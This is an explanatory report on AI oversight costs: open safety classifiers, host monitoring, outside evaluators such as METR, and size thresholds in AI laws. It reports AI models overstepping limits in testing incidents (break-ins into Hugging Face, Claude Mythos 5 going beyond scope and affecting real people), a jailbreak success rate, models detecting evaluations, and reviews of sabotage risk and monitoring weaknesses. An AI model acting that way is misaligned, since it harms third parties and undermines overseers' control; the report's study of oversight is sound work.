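OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The model writes out its reasoning about how the operator's policy applies, then gives a label. A reviewer can read this reasoning, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning may misstate the policy.

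In OpenAI's hardest test, a classifier had to label content correctly under several policies at once. The larger open model got every label right in 46.3 per cent of cases and the smaller one in 43.6 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner. OpenAI therefore has a clearer lead over users of its free tool than it appeared to have on the public test sets.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies. Each classifier had to find exactly which rules a conversation broke. At the easiest level, the rules were independent. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed the rules in invented concepts. The table shows how often each classifier found the exact set of broken rules.

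| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| With invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

An operator can block a request after finding one serious violation, so it may not need the exact set. Even so, a small company that pastes a long policy with many exceptions into the free classifier will probably get poor results. It can do much better by checking one rule at a time, but it must then pay for more checks. Policies at the middle level had about 29 rules on average. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists the larger classifier at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. If each check reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200, checking a million conversations costs $420 with one check per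 conversation and about $12,200 with 29.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI reduces its costs by screening content with cheaper classifiers first. It sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues, and intervenes if the Safety Reasoner finds a problem.

Mistral, a French developer, released a much smaller classifier, Shieldstral, in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and answers one yes-or-no question at a time. The operator's message has three parts: an instruction about how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the content itself. The classifier doesn't write out any reasoning. It calculates a raw score for "yes" and another for "no", and software converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

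s = e^(yes score) / (e^(yes score) + e^(no score))

If the raw scores are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", s is about 0.88. The standard threshold is 0.5, so the software flags the content. An operator can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, or change the question to apply a different rule.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) compares the Shieldstral classifier with the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard using F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Both averaged 84.9 per cent on text. On a separate set of unfamiliar policies, Shieldstral scored 91.3 per cent and gpt-oss-safeguard 94.1 per cent. Mistral created that set itself using other AI models, so an independent test might give a different result. Shieldstral also scored lower on one multilingual test, at 70.3 per cent against 83.9 per cent.

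Shieldstral's training supports the earlier point that developers can partly replace customer data with generated examples. Mistral had a model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a similar one. Adding these examples raised an early version's score on unfamiliar policies from 61.1 to 84.4 per cent. Mistral also used 45 million examples from public data, which other developers can collect too.

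According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the classifier runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a small host could check every request instead of a sample. The 9-billion-parameter classifier in *CoPE* (2025) takes less than 200 milliseconds per check on a single A100, a more powerful processor. Even handling one request at a time, it could check at least 432,000 a day.

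Musubi's PolicyLM, also from 2026, is even smaller, with 1 billion parameters. The operator lists its own categories with a line or two of rules for each, and PolicyLM returns a probability for each one. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* recommends two thresholds for custom policies, 0.115 for balanced results and 0.435 for fewer false alarms. The first threshold would flag a post that scores 0.2 for hateful content, but the second would not.

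Baseten, which hosts PolicyLM, gives no accuracy scores and describes the classifier as "triage, not authority", meaning that a person or a stronger model should make important decisions. PolicyLM relies more on the content than on a close reading of the policy, so the result may not change when an operator changes a single clause. The policy and the content must also fit within a combined 2,048 tokens, which rules out long conversations.

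All these classifiers work better with a carefully written policy. ROOST notes that small platforms without safety teams often lack one, and it shares examples they can adapt. Ponak reports in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with short ones in ROOST's own tests.

Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that Mistral has no hosted version of the classifier, so each operator must install and run its own copy. A person who downloads a model to misuse it can leave the classifier out.

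Published model weights can't be recalled, which makes a dangerous model hard to control but is an advantage in a safety tool. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls gpt-oss-safeguard a resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", unlike Smyte's service.

### Who monitors open-weight models in the cloud?

Many customers pay a host to run open-weight models for them, and the host can see the requests that the developer can't. AWS sells access to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team, along with open-weight models from OpenAI and Mistral. Smaller companies such as Baseten also host open-weight models.

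The developer learns very little from this traffic. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each provider's models in accounts the provider can't enter. AWS charges $1.85 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V3.2, while DeepSeek's own service charged $0.42 when the model came out in December 2025. Customers may pay the higher price because they value AWS's security or don't want to send their data to China.

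However, the host may not monitor them closely. AWS makes customers responsible for what they and their users put into a model and generate with it. It reserves the right to use automated detection to enforce its own terms and the model provider's, but doesn't promise to do so. AWS keeps traffic from some closed models for review, but not from OpenAI's open-weight models.

Microsoft's terms go further for the models it sells directly. Microsoft says its software and staff analyse requests and answers for harmful content and signs of misuse, but customers with a managed account can apply to change this monitoring. Such customers are usually large organisations, so small customers may have less choice about how closely Microsoft monitors them.

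A host can spread the fixed cost of monitoring over many models, as a vendor spreads it over many customers. A host that employed the $12 million team from the earlier invented example and served ten models that each brought in $60 million would spend 2 per cent of the total on the team, compared with 20 per cent for one small developer. A small open-weight developer could benefit from this monitoring without paying for it.

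Monitoring by hosts would help small developers but favour large hosts over small ones. A cloud company already has fraud investigators, security staff and contacts in the police, while a small host has to acquire them or do without. Large hosts can also compete with the developers they serve. Amazon sells its own Nova models and has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, so a small developer that depends on either for monitoring depends on a rival.

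Competition between hosts limits this advantage because several can offer the same weights. If AWS charged more for monitoring, a customer could use the same model through another host or run it privately. A host that monitors strictly may lose business for the same reason. Large hosts will gain from their oversight capacity mainly when customers want it, as banks do, or when the law requires every host to have it.

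Chinese open-weight developers show that a model's quality can be quite separate from its oversight. In the *SafePyramid* tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 identified the exact set of broken rules in about 32 and 31 per cent of cases across the three levels, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-5.5, and cost much less to run. The figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was 26 per cent. A small host could therefore use a Chinese model to moderate another model.

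A model that can recognise a violation may still comply with harmful requests. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528, with a common jailbreak. The model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the test. A host that offers such a model needs stronger filters than one whose models refuse most of these requests.

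### Would a monitoring duty exclude open weights?

A law that required every developer to monitor all use of its models would in effect ban open-weight models, even if it never mentioned them. Closed developers could comply by spending money on monitoring, but open-weight developers could comply only by not publishing their weights.

In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2024), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues warn that some rules that look neutral would put a much heavier burden on open developers. For example, if a developer were liable for everything others did with its model, publishing the weights would mean accepting a risk it could not control. They also argue that policymakers should look at marginal risk, meaning how much more harm someone could do with an open-weight model than with closed models or existing tools such as search engines.

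Such a law would also harm small companies that have never trained a model. They use open-weight models to build products without depending on a large developer, and as classifiers for oversight. A badly written duty could deprive them of some of the best tools for complying with it. Closed frontier developers would also face less competition.

The opposing view is that unequal treatment can be fair when the risks are unequal. Harris (2024), a former Meta researcher, argues in *Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous* that regulators should pause new open releases until developers meet safety requirements. He points out that people can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that its developer can't recall it once it's released. On this view, a developer shouldn't be excused from having to stop its model from helping someone make a weapon just because its business model makes that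 impossible.

Casper and colleagues support the factual part of this argument, but they don't call for a ban, and they describe benefits of openness such as independent research on DeepSeek R1. Three of them, Bommasani, Klyman and Longpre, also wrote *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. One can therefore accept that nobody can monitor downloaded weights and still oppose rules that would prevent their release.

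The disagreement is largely about how dangerous a particular model is. If a model can do only minor harm, such as helping someone write a rude email, a monitoring duty would exclude open developers for almost no benefit. Monitoring may prevent a disaster if the model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and filters that the user can delete are a poor substitute. A rule that applied only above a tested level of danger would be easier to defend than one that applied to every model.

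The value of monitoring a closed model also depends on how soon an equally capable open-weight model will appear. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If these are right, monitoring a dangerous closed model may only delay a determined attacker by that long. Supporters of openness could conclude that monitoring achieves little. Their opponents could reply that the delay gives defenders time to prepare, and that restricting open release would lengthen it.

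One test of whether a rule is protectionist is whether it allows other ways of reaching the same level of safety. If an open developer shows that its filtered model stays harmless after expert fine-tuning, a rule that still required user monitoring would protect closed developers more than the public. But if fine-tuning made the model harmful, refusing permission to release it would be a judgement about risk, even if a closed competitor could sell a similar model.

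### What the law requires now

Neither the European Union nor California requires developers to monitor every copy of a published model. The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from preparing some of the technical documents that closed developers must prepare for regulators and business customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts use by companies with many users, as Meta's Llama licence does.

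The exemption ends if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Open and closed developers then have the same duties to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. An open developer can do most of this, but it has fewer ways to reduce risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. A filter that users can remove would do little to meet that standard.

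Incident reporting is more flexible. The code suggests that developers search news and police reports, research papers and public databases for incidents, and make it easy for users to report them. A developer can do this without reading anyone's conversations, though it will learn of fewer incidents than a company that monitors its own service.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no general exemption for open weights either. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deployment. The developer must publish a report on the model and notify the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. An open developer may never discover an incident that a closed developer would see in its logs, so the notification duty can be lighter for open developers.

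The wording of a legal duty can decide whether developers can release their models openly. The first version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Critics objected that nobody could shut down a downloaded model, and legislators later limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

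SB 53 regulates the companies that train frontier models, not those that only host them. AWS hosts DeepSeek's models and can see the requests users send to them, which DeepSeek can't, but the law doesn't require AWS to look for misuse. Lawmakers could require hosts to do this monitoring without making open release impossible. They would have to decide what to expect of small hosts, and the requirement still wouldn't cover users who run private copies.

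## Do outside evaluators help smaller developers or depend on large ones?

A small developer can test its own model thoroughly and still lose a bank's business, because the bank has no reason to trust the results. A favorable report from a respected outside evaluator might change the bank's mind. But the developer has to find an evaluator with time available, and the best-known ones have mostly examined the largest AI companies.

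### Who does the evaluating?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated in January that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in yearly funding.

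Most evaluators specialise. METR mainly studies what AI agents can do without supervision and whether they might escape their developers' control. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio tests whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Irregular tests models' hacking skills and security. Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to break models' safeguards, and publishes a ranking of AI agents by how often they cheat.

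Outside evaluators get their money from different places. METR relies on donors, and its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for a long assessment that autumn, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

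The consulting company Accenture is a much larger newcomer. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, several times AISI's budget.

| Evaluator | Main source of money | What it gets to see | Developers examined include |
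|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Unreleased models, internal reports and data, staff | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Donations and developers' payments | Unreleased models and some of their written reasoning | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Irregular, Gray Swan | Investors and clients | Mostly the models themselves | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Accenture | Anthropic and its own funds | Access like an employee's | Anthropic |
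| UK AISI | Taxpayers | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers | US models before release, and published Chinese models | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek |

### How much can an evaluator see?

Brundage and his co-authors distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests to a model and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, logs and internal documents.

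They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusions. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly judges one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 go further, but nobody yet has the technology or procedures to carry them out. A level 4 audit would have to rule out that the company had deceived the auditor about anything important.

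Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced ones. They count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, so the proposal would not cover a small developer whose model is further behind.

In January 2026, the best evaluations reached Level 1, and most fell short of it. Evaluators usually had black-box access for a few weeks at most, and often only for days. Some faced strict request limits, or found that the developer had changed the model halfway through the tests. In the deepest pilots that Brundage and his co-authors knew of, evaluators had interviewed a single staff member.

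Access at Anthropic has since improved a great deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

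Since 2025 METR has reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The reviewers can read passages withheld from the public, then say whether the argument holds up and whether the omissions matter. Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed before publication. The reviews seem to have some influence, since after a later one METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report.

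The October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was much more critical. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

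In its longer assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

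Readers can check little of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

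A companion review shows why it helps to have someone compare the public and private evidence. In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

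When an evaluator has deeper access to confidential evidence, readers have to rely more on its judgement, so its reputation matters more. A small developer might find a new evaluator that could start immediately, but the report would persuade few people who had never heard of either company. Demand is therefore likely to concentrate on a few famous evaluators, much as websites kept the best-known vendors after the GDPR.

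Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its published criticisms are reasonable evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The point about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its federal examiners.

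Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worrying that talk of auditing is ahead of the science because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify. This is a particular problem for small developers. A well-known company can benefit from being open even if the review it publishes is long and inconclusive, but an unknown company needs something closer to a pass mark, which doesn't exist.

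### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees to explain what the documents leave out. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can do this.

OpenAI asked METR to investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The researcher Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

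OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes a public statement in which OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

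Korbak's account is very different. He wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said she was told the problem was her access to an executive's email, which, by her account, OpenAI had given her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and said they feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting its access.

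The published facts don't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and it may be unable to discuss them. But only Korbak's account involves METR directly, and OpenAI hasn't published anything that would confirm or refute it. METR's work with OpenAI did not visibly stop. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses. But they may have done the testing before the dismissals.

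Whatever the reason, employees at any AI company may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. A developer could reduce that hesitation by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases. At a small developer, the evaluator's contact may be the only safety engineer, so no colleague could replace them and it would be obvious who had spoken.

### When the auditor needs the client

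Brundage and his co-authors warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may approve almost anything. They cite Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, received about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting, and an honest audit would have put both payments at risk.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a similar concern, because Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company accepts that paying Accenture directly is not ideal and that pooled or government funding would be better.

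Accenture's size gives it some protection against the loss of a client. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be less than 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion. Losing one client would be much harder for a specialist firm with only three or four.

A small developer has an advantage here. An established evaluator would not suffer much from losing a client with $60 million in revenue, so it has little reason to flatter that client. Its report on the small developer may deserve more trust than its report on its biggest client.

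An evaluator that doesn't charge developers can still depend on them for access to their models. Each developer decides whether METR may test its next model. An evaluator whose reputation and donations come from examining the most advanced models has a reason to stay on good terms with the few companies that make them.

AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage co-founded after working at OpenAI, is trying to improve these arrangements. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is a think tank and does not aim to become an auditor, although it plans some pilot audits. It helps write standards, develops tools and proposes policies. One of its tools, BenchRisk, rates the quality of the tests that developers use. An auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and publish the rating without revealing the tests.

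AVERI's money comes from foundations, individuals and a company working on AI insurance, and no donor provides more than half. Some donors are current or former employees of frontier developers, and several of those developers have offered AVERI free use of their models. A small developer can't order an audit from AVERI, but it could benefit later if common standards and tools make audits cheaper.

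### Which developers get examined?

So far, outside evaluators have given most of their attention to the largest developers. In January, Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Google published fewer details about its own. Meta, Mistral and xAI used outside evaluators less consistently. The researchers knew of no Chinese model that an outside evaluator had tested before release.

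METR's published company reviews since then follow the same pattern. Nearly all concern Anthropic or OpenAI, although METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covered Google and Meta. The report assessed the risk of AI agents used inside those four companies acting against their developers' wishes.

Evaluators can't examine every developer, so they choose partly by how dangerous a system might be and partly by how much they expect to learn. A new model that might escape human control deserves more attention than a small company's customer service model. This order makes sense for public safety, but it can leave a newcomer without the report it needs to win customers.

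The shortage may get worse. If each of five frontier developers took in six full-time evaluators, as Anthropic has, they would need 30 people, which may be more than METR's entire staff at the start of the year. Anthropic and other companies have pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Donations and Accenture's investment will pay for more staff, but some specialists, such as people who understand both AI and weapons, take years to train.

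Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must arrange outside evaluations of their most capable models unless they can't find qualified evaluators. A small developer that can't find one therefore doesn't break the code, but it still has no evaluation report to show a bank.

Prices are hard to judge because contracts between evaluators and developers are usually confidential. As a rough guide to the labour involved, METR's long assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people 11 weeks, or just over half a person-year. If a skilled evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, that labour would cost about $210,000, or 0.35 per cent of the example developer's $60 million revenue.

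The developer's own work could easily cost more, because someone has to prepare documents, arrange secure access, answer questions and check the report for secrets. Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge that some start-ups may abandon a product because they can't manage even a basic audit. Embedded evaluation would be out of proportion for a company with ten employees, since a team like METR's at Anthropic would have more than one evaluator for every two employees. If customers came to expect embedded evaluation from every developer, it would favour large developers however good the small ones were.

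Open-weight developers are easier to examine in some respects. Anyone with enough computing power can download their models and get white-box access without permission or a contract. The US government's tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528, described earlier, needed no help from DeepSeek. An open-weight developer that can't get an evaluator to test its model before release may therefore still get an independent test afterward. By then the developer can't withdraw the weights, and the results won't cover how it chose its training data or monitors its hosted service.

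Outside evaluators may make better use of their scarce time by reviewing a developer's methods than by running the tests themselves. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it showed outside reviewers, including METR, drafts of its plans for testing whether fine-tuning could make the model dangerous. The reviewers recommended improvements, but OpenAI did the expensive testing. A small open-weight developer could ask for similar help, and a few days of expert advice would be much easier to find than months of testing.

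### Tests that go wrong

A developer that hires an evaluator still needs staff who can investigate incidents, because the tests can do harm. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on, which was normal for such tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

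A separate evaluation partner built the tests that led to the Claude break-ins Anthropic reported in July. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant.

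In this case, preparing for an outside review exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. But METR could not have discovered the fourth incident if Anthropic had not kept the records. A small developer would have far fewer transcripts to search, but it would still need to store them, understand them and warn the victims. Its contract with the evaluator should also specify who pays if a test damages someone else's computer.

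### What free testing software can do

A small developer that can't get an evaluator can use some of the same software. AISI released Inspect, its framework for testing AI models, in May 2024 for anyone to use and change. A test in Inspect starts with a set of tasks. A solver controls how the model attempts them, including which tools it may use and how many tries it gets, and a scorer marks the results. Inspect can run code the model writes in a sealed-off environment and keeps a detailed log of each attempt. It also works with a large collection of ready-made tests, so a developer could give its model standard hacking challenges and compare its score with those of well-known models.

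Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for behaviour that fixed questions may miss. A tester writes a short instruction, for example to check whether the model will hide a mistake from its employer. An "auditor" model then invents a situation, plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back and try another. A "judge" model reads the finished conversations and scores them for faults such as deception. The first release came with 111 instructions, which Anthropic had tried on 14 models.

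Such tests can be cheap. If a developer ran 500 Petri conversations, each using 200,000 tokens across all three models at an average price of $5 per million tokens, the total would be $500. An employee would need much longer to read the most worrying conversations and decide whether the judge had understood them.

Evaluators keep some of their tests secret because a developer can train its model on any published test. Testing for some dangers also requires expertise that can't be downloaded. AISI, for example, can consult people with secret knowledge of weapons. The most capable models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a simulated conversation that reveals no problems may be misleading.

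Software also can't make a developer's tests of its own models independent. A bank will wonder whether the developer ran 20 tests and published the best one. An evaluator could remove much of that doubt without repeating all the work. The developer would announce its tests in advance, run them in Inspect and hand over the logs, and the evaluator would rerun a random sample. If the developer had falsified a fifth of its results, and rerunning a false result always exposed it, the chance that 20 reruns would all miss the fraud would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. The reruns would take days instead of months, although they wouldn't show whether the developer had chosen the right tests.

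### Paying for newcomers

For now, outside evaluation is scarce and mostly serves large developers. Free software has made the simplest part of the work widely available, but the most influential reports require people and access that only a few companies have arranged. This is partly because large developers have the most dangerous models, so evaluators' focus on them is not necessarily unfair to small developers. Small developers will still be at a commercial disadvantage if buyers start to ask for a report before signing a contract.

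Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to letting each developer pay its own auditor. Insurers or business customers in high-risk industries could pay, a regulator could run a common fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. The researchers don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence about how well they work.

A levy proportional to revenue would suit small developers best. At 0.1 per cent, the example developer would pay $60,000 a year, less than a third of the estimated price of one assessment. Anthropic would have paid about $33 million on its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, enough for more than 150 assessments at that price. But those assessments would need about 83 full-time evaluators, more than METR and Apollo Research together employed in January, so much of the early money would have to go on recruitment and training.

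The fund would still have to decide whom to examine first. If it went strictly by danger, the largest developers would still come first, now partly at their small competitors' expense. It could instead reserve part of its budget for newcomers and offer those with weaker models a quick check of their own test results. A newcomer whose model neared a dangerous level of ability would need a full evaluation, and the public would have as much reason as the developer to want it done promptly.

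## Do size thresholds in AI laws protect smaller developers?

An industry levy would help small developers by making large ones pay more. Lawmakers have so far preferred to exempt small developers from the most demanding duties. California, New York and Illinois do this with a revenue threshold. The European Union's rules for the most capable models have no such threshold but make some allowances for small firms.

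### Who has to do what

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies two tests. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It is a large frontier developer if it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including revenue from its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use the same tests.

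Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code for models with systemic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties January 2028 | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
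| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same | Presumed over 10²⁵ |
| Full duties apply to | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | All signatories with covered models, with easier terms for small firms |
| Every covered developer publishes | Basic facts about each new model | Same | Same | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
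| Large developers also publish | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with the framework from January 2028, plus a redacted audit report | No separate category |
| Incident report due within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit from January 2028 | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
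| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by the AI Act |

The state laws require little of a frontier developer below the $500 million threshold. For each new model, it must publish facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions, which could fit on one page. It must also report incidents, and it may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish staff who report dangers. The fines in the table apply only to large developers.

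The $60 million developer from the earlier examples would probably have no duties, since few companies of that size can afford 10²⁶ calculations. It could also fine-tune a larger company's model without becoming a frontier developer, because California and New York appear to count only the computing power a company has used itself.

The three state laws overlap so much that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. A developer that complies with one has done much of the work of complying with the others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the main differences between the California and New York laws, such as New York's registration scheme and its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

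Europe's lower threshold could cover more small firms. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations within a few years, and urged the European Commission to update it. Otherwise, a company well behind the frontier could have duties meant for the leaders. The code does let small firms simplify some tasks, for example by giving one director the job that a larger company would give to a committee.

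One of the code's shortcuts favors established developers. A company can skip outside evaluation if its new model poses no more risk than a "safe reference model" that it knows well. A company is presumed to know its own models well enough, but a newcomer has no earlier model. It could use another company's model only if it had the parameters and everything else needed for a full risk assessment, which rules out competitors' closed models and probably many open-weight ones.

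### Crossing $500 million

A threshold spares small firms a fixed cost, but a developer that grows past it takes on the whole cost at once. Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $490 million in 2027 and $510 million in 2028. In January 2029 it becomes a large frontier developer. It must then publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and regularly send the states summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. California and Illinois require it to give staff a way to report dangers anonymously. New York and Illinois require it to register and pay a share of the states' administrative costs. Illinois also requires audits, but gives the developer 90 days before that duty begins.

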